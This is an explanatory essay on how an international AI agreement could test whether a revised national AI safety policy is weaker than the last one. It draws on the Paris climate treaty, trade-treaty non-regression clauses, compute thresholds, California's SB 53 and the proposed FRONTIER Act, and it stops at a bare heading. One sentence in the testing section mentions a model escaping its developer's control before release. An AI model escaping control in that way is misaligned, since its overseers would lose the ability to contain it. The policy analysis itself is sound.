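# How to judge whether a new national AI safety policy is stronger or weaker than the one it replaces

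## Why an agreement would need a test of direction

A national AI safety policy is the set of laws and official rules a government uses to try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments revise these policies as the technology changes. An international agreement could let each country write its own policy but forbid it from replacing that policy with a weaker one. Such a no-backsliding rule works only if the parties can tell which of two policies is weaker. This is often hard, because a revision can tighten some parts of a policy while loosening others.

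In an imaginary country, the present policy covers AI models that companies sell to the public and that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The companies run the safety tests themselves, and a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its yearly revenue. Parliament then passes a revision that also covers models companies keep for internal use and requires an outside laboratory to test every covered model. But the revision also raises the training threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations, and lowers the maximum fine to 2 percent.

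The minister and the opposition can disagree about whether the new policy is stronger without either getting the facts wrong. The minister can point to the internal models and the outside laboratory, while the opposition can point to the fines and to the models between the two figures, which the law no longer covers.

### Pledge-and-review

Under a pledge-and-review agreement, each country sets its own commitments and others review them at intervals. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement of 2015, the climate treaty under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Every five years, each party submits a new "nationally determined contribution", its own plan for limiting emissions. *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) counts twenty years of failed attempts to negotiate a treaty with binding emission targets before governments switched to this design. The earlier Kyoto Protocol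 set its targets by collective negotiation. According to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, that strictness probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States, while the Paris Agreement has more than 190 parties.

Wide membership had drawbacks. Harvard International Review points out that a government can promise little because it expects no consequences, and that it may hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to its own shortfall. Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) describe a deliberate trade-off in which flexibility made the institution robust but often less effective.

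A ban on weakening would restore a little of the assurance that countries lose when each sets its own level of safety policy. Each country would start from the level it chose, so they would not have to negotiate how much each must do, which is where the climate talks kept failing. Countries have reason to want this assurance with AI because safety duties take developers' time and money, and a government that sees its neighbours tighten their rules could loosen its own to attract business. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives this competitive pressure as one of the reasons researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation alone.

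The ban on weakening a policy also gives a government a reason to start with a weak one. How strong that reason is depends on the test. If every loosened clause counts as a breach, a cautious government will promise very little at first. It has less to fear from an ambitious first policy if the test allows honest corrections.

### Two rules, one missing test

Under a no-backsliding rule, a country could reissue the same policy for decades and still comply. A progression rule is more demanding because each new policy must be stronger than the last. The Paris Agreement has a progression rule. Under Article 4.3, each new contribution "will represent a progression beyond the Party's then current nationally determined contribution". Article 4.11 also lets a party adjust its contribution between rounds, with a view to making it more ambitious.

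It is debatable which rule would suit AI. Climate policy aims for a balance between the greenhouse gases people emit and those they remove, and until the world reaches it, countries can always do more. AI safety has no agreed quantity to aim for, so a progression rule might force a government to add duties to a policy that already works, just to show progress. But models keep getting more capable, and an unchanged policy may protect people less each year. Under either rule, somebody has to be able to tell whether a revision made the policy stronger or weaker.

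The Paris Agreement shows what happens when nobody can tell whether a new commitment is stronger than the last. Under Article 4.3, each country's next climate contribution "will" go beyond its current one. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion, read this provision as binding and held that contributions "must become more demanding over time". Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, doubts that reading, despite having acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings. Eleven of the nineteen provisions in Article 4 use "shall", the usual treaty word for a duty, but the drafters chose "will" for this one, so Rajamani takes it as a strong expectation short of an obligation.

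The dispute has little practical effect within the treaty, because no treaty body may apply the rule to a party's contribution. The expert teams that check countries' reports are not allowed to review whether a contribution is adequate. The compliance committee has begun considering 171 parties for breaching the duty to submit a contribution, but it cannot examine what a contribution contains. The global stocktake, held every five years, considers only collective progress. On progression, each party gives its own account of how it "considers" that it has met Article 4.3.

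Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement lets each party choose the measure and baseline for its own progress, and India's latest contribution shows how much room this leaves. *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet* compares India's targets for 2035 with those for 2030. All three numerical targets went up, so India made progress under the article's wording. But if the economy grows at the same rate under both plans (the paper tries rates from 5 to 8 percent a year), the new plan lets total emissions rise faster each year between 2030 and 2035 than the old one did between 2020 and 2030. The required yearly fall in emissions per unit of economic output drops to half its earlier pace. India could do this without breaking the rule. AI safety policies would be harder to compare, because they have no common unit like the tonnes used for emissions.

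### How far the idea has reached AI

No AI agreement in force appears to contain a no-backsliding rule or a progression rule. One of the most recent multilateral texts is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is unrelated to the Paris climate treaty. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026, promising strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If such an authority lowered its standards, the commitment would weaken too, and no clause in the declaration prevents this.

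The Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation whose treaties non-members can join, has gone further by drafting a legally binding treaty. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute, describes how the Council began negotiating the first binding international treaty on AI in spring 2022. The resulting framework convention opened for signature in 2024 and has drawn criticism for its exceptions for private and military activities.

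The discussion at the United Nations is at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day, he asked the Security Council for "common baselines" for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Common baselines differ from policies that each country writes for itself, but an agreement could include both by setting a shared minimum and barring countries from weakening policies that exceed it.

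Most researchers' proposals also start from a shared limit. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a common amount of training computation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreed ceiling on that computation that would rise once a certain condition is met. Countries would then have agreed to the loosening in advance, so nobody would need to judge whether one country's revision had weakened its policy.

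Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, proposes the closest thing to a progression rule for AI in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, a 2026 article on the website Pearls and Irritations. She would take voluntary commitments and regular updates from the climate treaty and add testing and verification from nuclear arms control. The agreement would include shared definitions, thresholds for closer scrutiny, incident reporting and independent testing, each "regularly reviewed and strengthened over time". Technical bodies would keep track of the technology, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments. Palacio does not say what would count as strengthening.

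### What a policy is made of

Comparing two policies is easier part by part, and four parts carry most of the weight.

A policy's scope is the set of developers, models and uses its duties apply to. It may cover only companies that sell models, or also those that give them away or keep them in-house.

Thresholds are the levels at which duties begin. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, while a capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Thresholds help determine who the law covers, but they are worth treating separately from scope because a government can change the number without changing the rest of the text. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It advises lawmakers to determine the desired outcome first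 and to provide for changing both the number and the metric if needed.

Testing duties specify who examines a model, when, and for what, but they are only as useful as the tests. Scholefield and colleagues describe AI model testing as an immature science in which rewording a question can change the result considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

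Enforcement powers are what the authorities can do to a developer who does not comply. Fines are the most familiar, but an authority may also be able to demand documents or halt a project. For example, the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would let a network of public AI safety institutes pause the development of a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

### Training compute and FLOP

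During training, a developer runs very large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. FLOP measures a total, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens to the distance a car has travelled, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

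Suppose a developer runs ten thousand chips without a pause, each performing 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP after a million seconds, or about twelve days, and 10^26 after about four months.

Legislators like this number partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it afterwards. They also like it because a model's errors fall fairly regularly as training compute grows, a pattern called scaling laws, and its practical abilities tend to grow too, though with jumps that are hard to predict. Very large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Experts don't treat the number as a measurement of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it as a filter to pick out models for a closer look, with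 some mechanism for updating it.

Two thresholds for training compute are the most common in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and adds duties for its developer, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU threshold as in force and the American one as revoked, since President Trump cancelled the order on taking office. The 10^26 threshold is still used in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced models, and it also appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Proposed treaties generally set lower thresholds, and those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

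Training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase, such as from 10^25 to 10^26, takes about a year and a half. Whether the EU should raise its figure is a separate dispute.

The thresholds also do not show which policy is stricter. The American order attached a duty to report, while the European law attached a longer list of obligations, and a low threshold with light duties may protect people less than a high one with heavy duties. Most estimates of training compute include only the final run of the main training phase, whereas the EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. A government could therefore weaken its policy by changing what it counts, without changing the threshold.

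### The invented revision again

With the parts laid out, one can follow particular models through the change.

| Model | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On public sale, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Company's own tests, fines up to 6% | No duties |
| On public sale, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Company's own tests, fines up to 6% | Outside tests, fines up to 2% |
| Internal use only, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No duties | Outside tests, fines up to 2% |

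The smaller model on public sale loses all its safeguards, while the internal model, which had none, gains some. For the larger model on public sale, the new policy is stronger if an outside laboratory catches more problems than the bigger fine would have deterred, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it would.

To judge the whole policy, the parties have to make decisions that the texts of the two laws do not settle. They have to choose a baseline, the earlier policy against which they measure the new one, and decide whether to compare the wording or the protection people actually get. If they compare protection, they need to know how many models sit between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, what those models can do, and how many people use them. If such models have become harmless, raising the threshold looks like recalibration, a change that keeps the rule serving its purpose as well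 as before. If half the country relies on them and they can still do serious damage, raising it is regression.

Then the parties must decide whether a gain in one part of a policy can make up for a loss in another. If it can't, the invented revision fails because it lowers fines. Under that rule, a new policy would count as a clear improvement only if it were stronger in at least one part and weaker in none. If gains can offset losses, the revision could pass, but somebody would have to choose how much weight each part gets. The agreement would also have to name a body to apply the test and give it the power to examine what a policy contains.

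## What is compared: wording, protection and the baseline

A no-backsliding rule compares a new policy with a baseline, and its drafters have to specify what the new policy must not reduce. Trade and investment treaties have contained such rules for environmental law since 1992. These treaties offer many examples of how to word the test but very few of how to apply it. Their drafters also had to choose among several meanings of a "stronger" law.

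### Four meanings of "stronger"

A government that calls its new AI law stronger may mean that the wording is stricter, for example because "must" has replaced "should" or a list of duties has grown. It may mean that the law as a whole protects people more. It may also mean that developers have to spend more money and staff time and accept longer delays, or that AI systems actually do less harm. These four things often rise and fall together, but they can also change separately.

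A policy's wording can become weaker while its aim stays the same. Australia set its renewable energy target for 2020 both as 20 percent of electricity and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. Parliament later cut the second figure to 33,000, but could keep the 20 percent target because the original figure was based on an overestimate of how much electricity Australians would use. Wording can also become stronger without increasing protection. An AI law might change "developers should test for dangerous abilities" to "developers must", while another clause lets each developer decide what counts as a test.

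The work a law requires is a poor guide to how much protection it provides. A law could make developers print every test result and store the paper for thirty years, which would be expensive and protect nobody. A law can also remove most of the work and keep most of the protection, as the EU says it did with its charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imported goods. A 2025 reform exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes of a product a year. About 90 percent of importers no longer have to comply, but the European Commission says the charge still covers 99 percent of the emissions. An AI law that exempted hundreds of small developers but kept the few whose models could do serious damage would produce the same kind of dispute over whether to measure its scope by the number of companies or by the risk it covers.

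Everybody ultimately cares about actual harm, but it depends on much besides the law. Harm can rise under an excellent law because criminals get a capable model from abroad, or fall under a bad one because the most reckless company goes bankrupt. The law's effect is even harder to see when disasters are rare. Suppose a weaker law doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 5 to 10 percent. There would still be a 59 percent chance of five years without one, compared with 77 percent under the old law, so the other parties could learn very little from five years without a disaster.

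For a safety agreement, the level of protection seems the right thing to compare, because it is closer to the agreement's purpose than wording or effort, and a government has more control over it than over harm. Assessors have to infer it from the wording, the record of enforcement and what is known about the models. A country that mainly fears losing business to laxer neighbours might reasonably prefer to compare effort, since companies move in response to compliance costs. The treaties that already contain such rules grew largely out of this fear of losing business.

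### How treaties word the test

The first clause appeared in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Canada and Mexico signed in 1992. Americans feared that factories would move to Mexico to avoid the cost of environmental rules. The clause said that a party "should not waive or otherwise derogate from" its environmental measures to attract investors. The idea spread from investment to trade in 2000, when the United States and Jordan agreed to "strive to ensure" that they did not relax environmental laws to encourage trade. In the treaty that replaced NAFTA in 2020, "should" became "shall", and a party that breaks the rule can face economic countermeasures.

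Two law articles give the fullest account of these clauses. *No Retreat* (Mitchell and Munro, 2019) surveyed investment treaties and found that more than 130 countries had accepted such a clause in at least one. *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections* (Mitchell and Munro, 2023) put the count at 158 countries for investment and 109 for trade. Nearly all the investment clauses have two parts. One describes what a government must not do to its law, and the other limits when doing so counts as a breach, usually to cases where it encourages investment.

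Four verbs matter most in the wording: "weaken", "reduce", "waive" and "derogate from". *When Internal Politics Meet External Duties* (Akdogan, 2026) sorts the EU's trade agreements by which of these verbs they use. On this reading, weakening or reducing protection means changing the law itself. Waiving a law means exempting someone from it, and derogating from a law means ignoring it or limiting its application. In both cases the text of the law stays the same. For example, a parliament weakens the law if it halves the maximum fine for unsafe AI models, and a regulator waives the law if it tells one favoured developer to skip the tests this year.

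Some agreements, including the EU's with Canada, Singapore and Vietnam, have a binding ban only on waiving or derogating from protective laws, not on weakening them. Akdogan concludes that a party to these agreements may amend its law downwards if it stays above international minimum standards, because otherwise the separate ban on weakening in other agreements would be redundant. Mitchell and Munro read "derogate" much more broadly. They treat Ontario's repeal of its emissions trading scheme, and cuts to renewable energy support in Spain and Italy, as plain derogations. The two readings therefore differ on whether a government may repeal a protective law outright. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid the problem by banning derogation and weakening in separate sentences, as the EU's most recent agreements do.

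Even a well-chosen verb does not settle how to measure a reduction. Mitchell and Munro complain that the clauses are so varied and vague that they give arbitrators little guidance. Their later article uses a Czech case to show why. In 2005 the Czech Republic guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, expecting solar output to reach 15 gigawatt-hours by 2010. The price of solar panels collapsed, investors rushed in, and output reached 616 gigawatt-hours in 2010 and 2,182 in 2011. Consumers' bills rose steeply and the government cut the support. The cut weakened the law if the baseline is the level of support written into it, but not if the baseline is the amount of solar power the law was designed to produce, which the country still far exceeded.

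According to Mitchell and Munro, existing clauses take the law as written and make no allowance for a government that corrects a mistaken forecast. If the change affects investment, the clauses treat that government the same as one that cuts protection to please industry. Mitchell and Munro want future clauses to specify when a correction is legitimate. An AI agreement would need this even more, because forecasts about AI have a poor record and legislators will get numbers wrong.

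When UN members discussed a general environmental treaty, New Zealand and Canada objected that a ban on regression would encourage countries to start with weak policies. Mitchell and Munro doubt that most environmental treaties need such a ban, because a treaty that prescribes standards already forbids countries from falling below them. They see a use for it where each country sets its own commitments, as happens in pledge-and-review agreements, because it gives the others some assurance that those commitments will last.

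### The clause between the EU and the United Kingdom

The most developed example is in the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which the EU and the United Kingdom signed in December 2020 to govern their relations after Brexit. British companies would keep tariff-free access to the EU market, and the EU worried that Britain would loosen its rules and undercut European competitors. The agreement's chapter on environment and climate therefore forbids each side to "weaken or reduce" its levels of protection below those in place at the end of the transition period, 31 December 2020. Failing to enforce the law effectively also counts as weakening protection.

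The drafters defined environmental levels of protection as those "provided overall in a Party's law" to protect the environment, and listed eight areas, such as air quality, waste and chemicals. "Overall" suggests that a party may repeal one provision if others make up for it. The British government took this view in a leaked summary, writing that Britain could drop the EU laws it had inherited "so long as the overall level of protection does not fall" (reproduced in Leonelli, 2021, *From Extra-Territorial Leverage and Transnational Environmental Protection to Distortions of Competition*). But the definition also contains the phrase "including in each of the following areas", which seems to give every area a level of its own. That might mean a British gain on air quality can't make up for a loss on waste, but the text doesn't settle this.

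The EU's level of protection includes only protections common to all member states. If Denmark drops a rule stricter than EU law requires, the EU's level of protection has not fallen. An AI agreement would also need to settle whether regional laws count in any federal country. For example, California has its own law on advanced models, and a treaty would have to specify whether repealing that law would count against the United States.

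A party breaches the clause only if it weakens protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment between the Parties". This condition was added late. An earlier clause, in the part of the November 2018 draft Withdrawal Agreement meant to avoid a hard border in Ireland, said the level of protection must not be "reduced below the level provided by the common standards", as quoted by CISDL (2019), a research centre on sustainable development law. The quoted passage does not include the trade or investment condition, although its stated aim was the smooth running of a shared customs territory. The EU's proposal of March 2020 did not include the condition either.

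### What the trade condition screens out

Leonelli, the condition's main critic, gives examples of what the final clause does not cover. Nature conservation is on the list of protected policy areas, but it is hard to see how worse protection for British wildlife would affect trade with the EU. Sea or air pollution can cross the Channel and harm people in the EU without giving any British company an advantage. If Britain allowed more pesticide residue on food, people in Britain would eat that food, but it would fail EU product standards and stay out of the EU market. Leonelli concludes that this too would have no obvious effect on trade.

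The condition can also shift an argument away from protection. The agreement has a matching clause for labour standards. In October 2023 the EU raised concerns under that clause about a new British law that let employers require some staff to work during strikes in public services. Part of Britain's reply was that the law had no impact on trade or investment. Few public services compete between Britain and the EU, so that answer might well have succeeded whatever the law did to workers. Parliament has since repealed the law.

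A few words determine how hard the condition is to meet. "In a manner affecting trade" requires proof of an effect, whatever the government intended. An arbitration panel that interpreted the same phrase in a labour dispute between the United States and Guatemala required evidence that the lapse gave some employer a competitive advantage, and mostly found none. The EU's newer agreements instead forbid weakening "in order to encourage trade or investment". Akdogan reads that as a test of intent, which needs no proof of actual effects. But such a test would not cover a government that loosened its law for another reason, such as saving public money. Mitchell and Munro read "encourage" more loosely, as covering changes that make a country more attractive to capital, even through several intermediate steps.

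One reason to keep some condition of this kind is that it confines the treaty to changes the other side has a stake in and leaves each country otherwise free to run its own affairs. It may also make governments more willing to accept strong enforcement. Leonelli, who would have preferred the broader clause, says governments resist wide obligations when strong remedies back them. The final agreement narrowed the clause but lets the injured side respond to a breach by suspending some of its own obligations, which the EU's earlier trade agreements generally did not allow.

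A condition that a policy change must affect trade would miss much of what matters most in AI. A government that relaxed its rules to attract developers would probably meet the condition. A government that stopped requiring security for models a company keeps for internal use might not, since the company doesn't sell them and may gain no measurable advantage. Yet if thieves stole such a model, the damage could occur in any country. A condition based on risk to people in other countries would suit a safety agreement better, though that risk would be harder to prove than lost sales.

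### Whether enacted duties count before they apply

Governments often pass a duty years before it takes effect, and some postpone it as the date approaches. Under the EU-UK agreement, targets already in a party's environmental law at the end of 2020 belong to its baseline even if the date for meeting them is later. If, in 2025, Britain cancelled such a target due in 2030, it could not argue that nobody had yet been entitled to the result.

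Other agreements leave the matter open. The EU has twice postponed by a year its regulation to keep products linked to deforestation off the European market. Akdogan argues that this breaches the promise in many EU trade agreements to keep improving environmental law. It is less certain that a delay also breaches the duty to enforce existing law, because setting the starting date has traditionally been part of making the law rather than enforcing it. Akdogan thinks repeated postponements across several laws would at least support a reasonable claim of a breach. Proposals that a parliament has not adopted count only if the treaty protects "policies" as well as "laws". The EU has also postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which raises the same question about delay.

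The argument against counting duties that have not yet taken effect is that delaying them takes away nothing people already had. The duties may also depend on technical standards that are not ready, and a strict rule could make governments afraid to legislate early. But companies spend money preparing for these duties, and other countries may have joined the agreement because of what the law promised. If future duties didn't count, a government could get credit for an impressive law with a distant starting date, then postpone it indefinitely.

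It seems best to include duties that have not yet taken effect in the baseline, along with their start dates. If the government moves the start of a testing duty from January 2028 to January 2030, the loss is two years of testing. The other parties can then ask how much those two years matter and whether anything else protects people in the meantime, which is more informative than arguing about whether a delay is a reduction.

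### The last policy, the strongest so far, or a fixed date

Suppose, for simplicity, that we could score each policy by how much protection it provides. A country's first policy scores 100, its second scores 120, and it now proposes a third that scores 110. The proposal is stronger than the first policy but weaker than the second, which it would replace.

The EU-UK clause uses the original policy as its baseline, a standard that is clear but goes out of date. The agreement defines the EU's climate level of protection as a 40 percent cut in emissions by 2030. The EU has since raised its target to 55 percent, and the clause would let it return to 40. The parties agreed only that they "shall continue to strive to increase" their levels, which is too weak to protect later gains.

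EU negotiators had wanted more, because the member states had instructed them to seek an agreement that would stop the parties from lowering their protection to encourage trade once they had raised it above the starting level. The draft of March 2020 had a different rule, which Britain rejected. Once both sides had raised their protection, neither would have been allowed to fall below a level equivalent to the other's. Most commentators read this as a ban on either side undoing its own improvements, but Leonelli argues that it would have made the side with lower protection catch up with the other. Someone would then have had to decide when two different systems protect people equally well. Leonelli expects this to be easiest for emission targets and hardest where scientists disagree about the risk itself, as they do in much of AI policy.

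A country's new policy can be compared with its own last policy, without comparing countries. If no loss is ever allowed and everybody complies, the last policy on a single scale is also the strongest so far. The two baselines differ once a reduction is allowed to stand. For example, if a country's score falls from 120 to 110, nobody objects, and the next revision also scores 110, that revision shows no loss against the last policy but a loss of 10 against the strongest policy so far.

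Using the strongest policy so far as the baseline prevents a breach from lowering the standard for later policies. But it penalises experiments. A government that tried a very strict rule for a year and found it useless would have to keep it or replace it with something equally strong. Treaty drafters could reduce this problem by letting governments declare a measure temporary when they adopt it, so that its expiry would not count as weakening the policy.

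### Small losses that add up

Any workable rule will tolerate small losses, because these scores are uncertain and nobody wants a dispute over a trivial amendment. But if the tolerance applies to each revision separately, repeated small losses can undo the rule. Suppose a loss of up to 5 percent counts as insignificant, and a government lets the score fall by the full 5 percent at each revision. A policy that started at 100 would then score 100 × 0.95^*n* after *n* revisions.

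| Revisions | Score | Loss compared with the last policy | Loss compared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 90.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 77.4 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 59.9 | 5% | 40% |

After passing the test ten times, the government's policy has lost 40 percent of its original protection, and after fourteen revisions it has lost more than half. This would take decades if policies changed only every five years, but a government decides how often to amend its law and could divide one large cut into ten small ones. A stricter tolerance only slows the decline. At 1 percent, ten revisions still remove almost 10 percent of the protection.

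Measuring the tolerance from a baseline that doesn't move down solves this problem. With the original policy as the baseline, the second revision in the table fails, because 90.3 is below the floor of 95. Using the strongest policy so far as the baseline works equally well and also protects later improvements. An agreement could use the last policy as the baseline for routine reviews and add a floor that no series of revisions may go below. Nobody can score AI policies to within 5 percent, so reviewers would have to keep a record of the losses they had allowed and judge them together.

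### Whether to hold technology constant

The protection a baseline policy provides can change even if its text stays the same. Suppose a 2026 law requires developers to run a set list of safety tests, and the list catches eight in ten dangerous models. By 2030 models have changed, and the same list would catch only three in ten. The government replaces it with a new list that catches five in ten. The new list would have caught six in ten of the dangerous models of 2026.

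The new law caught five models in 2030, more than the old law would have caught that year. Two other comparisons make the new law look weaker. With technology held at its 2026 state, the new law would have caught six models where the old one caught eight, but this ignores the changes in models that prompted the revision. Comparing the old law's results in 2026 with the new law's results in 2030 shows a drop from eight to five, but most of that drop came from changes in technology.

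The fairest test of the revision itself applies both laws to the models of 2030. The old list would cover three of them and the new one covers five, so the government strengthened its policy. This comparison also shows the other parties whether they would be safer if the government kept the old law. But the baseline gets weaker as the old law becomes outdated. Once the old list covers no models, any replacement passes the test, as does doing nothing.

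Measuring against the results of 2026 would prevent that decay, but it would require governments to tighten their laws continually just to maintain those results. That is a demanding obligation for a rule that sounds like a promise not to go backwards, and a government might breach it without changing its law. An agreement could instead judge each revision on the basis of current technology and separately require every country to check, at each review, whether its existing law still covers the models it was written for.

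## Ranking scope, testing duties and enforcement powers

Once the parties to an agreement have a baseline, they can compare the old policy with the new one part by part. For each part they need only an ordinal scale, which shows which version is stronger but not by how much. For example, a regulator that can inspect a laboratory ranks above one that can only write letters to it. Many revisions of scope, testing duties and enforcement powers are easy to rank this way, but several that American lawmakers have drafted since 2025 are not.

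### Scope as a list

To compare scope, assessors can list every developer, model and use that each policy covers. If the new list contains everything on the old list and more, the new scope is wider. If each list has entries that the other lacks, the two scopes cannot be ranked this way. This method, which mathematicians call set inclusion, does not require assessors to judge how much any entry matters. For example, a law that covered models on public sale and now also covers models in internal use has a wider scope, regardless of how risky internal use is.

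The method fails when a revision widens a law's scope in one way and narrows it in another. Suppose a law covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Parliament then lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 but exempts developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law now covers a large company whose biggest model took 3 × 10^25 operations, but no longer covers a start-up that used 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $40 million a year.

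The $500 million figure comes from California's SB 53. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. But all frontier developers have to publish a "transparency report" on their models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Because SB 53's scope varies by duty, assessors would need a separate list of covered developers for each one.

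The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, defines a large developer differently. LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* showed it pending in a House committee in September. The bill starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer is "large" if, over the past 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Three invented companies, each with a model above 10^26 operations, show how the two tests differ.

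| Revenue | AI spending over three years | Under SB 53 | Under the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $600 million a year | $300 million | Large | Not large |
| $30 million a year | $4 billion | Not large | Large |
| None yet | $4 billion | Not large | Not large |

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of this kind, and the summary lists SB 53 as one of its targets. If Congress replaced SB 53 with the FRONTIER Act, the company in the top row would lose most of its duties and the one in the middle row would gain them. Neither law would impose the heavier duties on the company in the bottom row, however capable its models were.

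In such cases it helps to check which companies actually fall in the gap. If no company resembles the top row, the loss is hypothetical, and other countries have little reason to object. Companies might still enter the gap later, because training gets cheaper and they can stay under a limit on purpose. A government that moves two limits at once could publish the names of the developers that are no longer covered, and reviewers could check at the next round whether others have joined them.

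Set inclusion can also be too harsh. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bill lets the regulator raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. Under set inclusion, every use of that power would count as narrowing the law, even if the regulator only raised the revenue threshold in line with inflation.

### Four questions about testing

A testing duty has at least four features that assessors can rank separately.

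| Question | From weaker to stronger |
| --- | --- |
| Who tests? | The developer; an outsider the developer picks; an outsider with a government licence; the government |
| When? | After release; before release; before internal use; during training |
| With what access? | The public version; a version without safety filters; the company's internal records as well |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing; publication; a report to the authorities; a duty to fix the problem; no release |

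The order within each row is debatable, since a government agency with three engineers may test worse than a licensed firm with fifty. But if a revision moves a duty up in one row and down in none, most people would accept that the duty has become stricter.

Suppose the old law made developers assess a model themselves before training it, while the new law makes an outside laboratory test it before release. The new duty ranks higher on who does the assessment but lower on when it happens. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to forecast its abilities from smaller models and check that the computers are secure. That could prevent the model from being stolen during training or escaping the company's control before release. The outside test would come too late to prevent either. But a developer that badly wants to release a model may persuade itself that the model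 can't help anyone make a bioweapon, and an outside laboratory is more likely to notice the mistake. A ranking by strictness can't show which duty protects people better, because that depends on which of these failures is more likely.

While drafting SB 53, California's legislators traded an audit requirement for a broader definition of catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version under which auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. That version counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. The final law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lowers the threshold to more than 50, so developers' own assessments have to cover more risks. It has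 no audit requirement, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that developers must disclose the involvement of outside evaluators only "if any" took part.

An audit like the one California dropped checks whether a company kept its promises, but not whether the promises were any good. If a developer's safety plan says it will test for hacking skills once a year, it passes by doing so. The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of check. As the think tank Foundation for American Innovation explains, large developers would need a third party to certify that they follow their plan, while only "very large" ones would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. To count as very large, a developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months.

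Checking only whether a company follows its own safety plan rewards it for promising little, much as a no-backsliding rule rewards a country for starting with a weak policy. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by letting the regulator set minimum contents for safety plans. The adequacy check has a different weakness, because it accepts a company's risk mitigation if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who expects a model to cure several diseases could approve it at a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful model.

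Policies that require outside testing also differ in who counts as an outsider. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that they would certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors under such a rule to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

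Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and get its methods approved. It would lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill also shields licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which gives them one less reason to be careful. Even so, its evaluators should rank one step above those in Anthropic's draft.

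Some testing duties barely change what companies do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026, found that the American state bills that became law were the modest ones mirroring industry practice. Such a law adds little protection at first, but becomes useful if competition later tempts a developer to drop a test it used to run voluntarily.

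### Enforcement powers on paper

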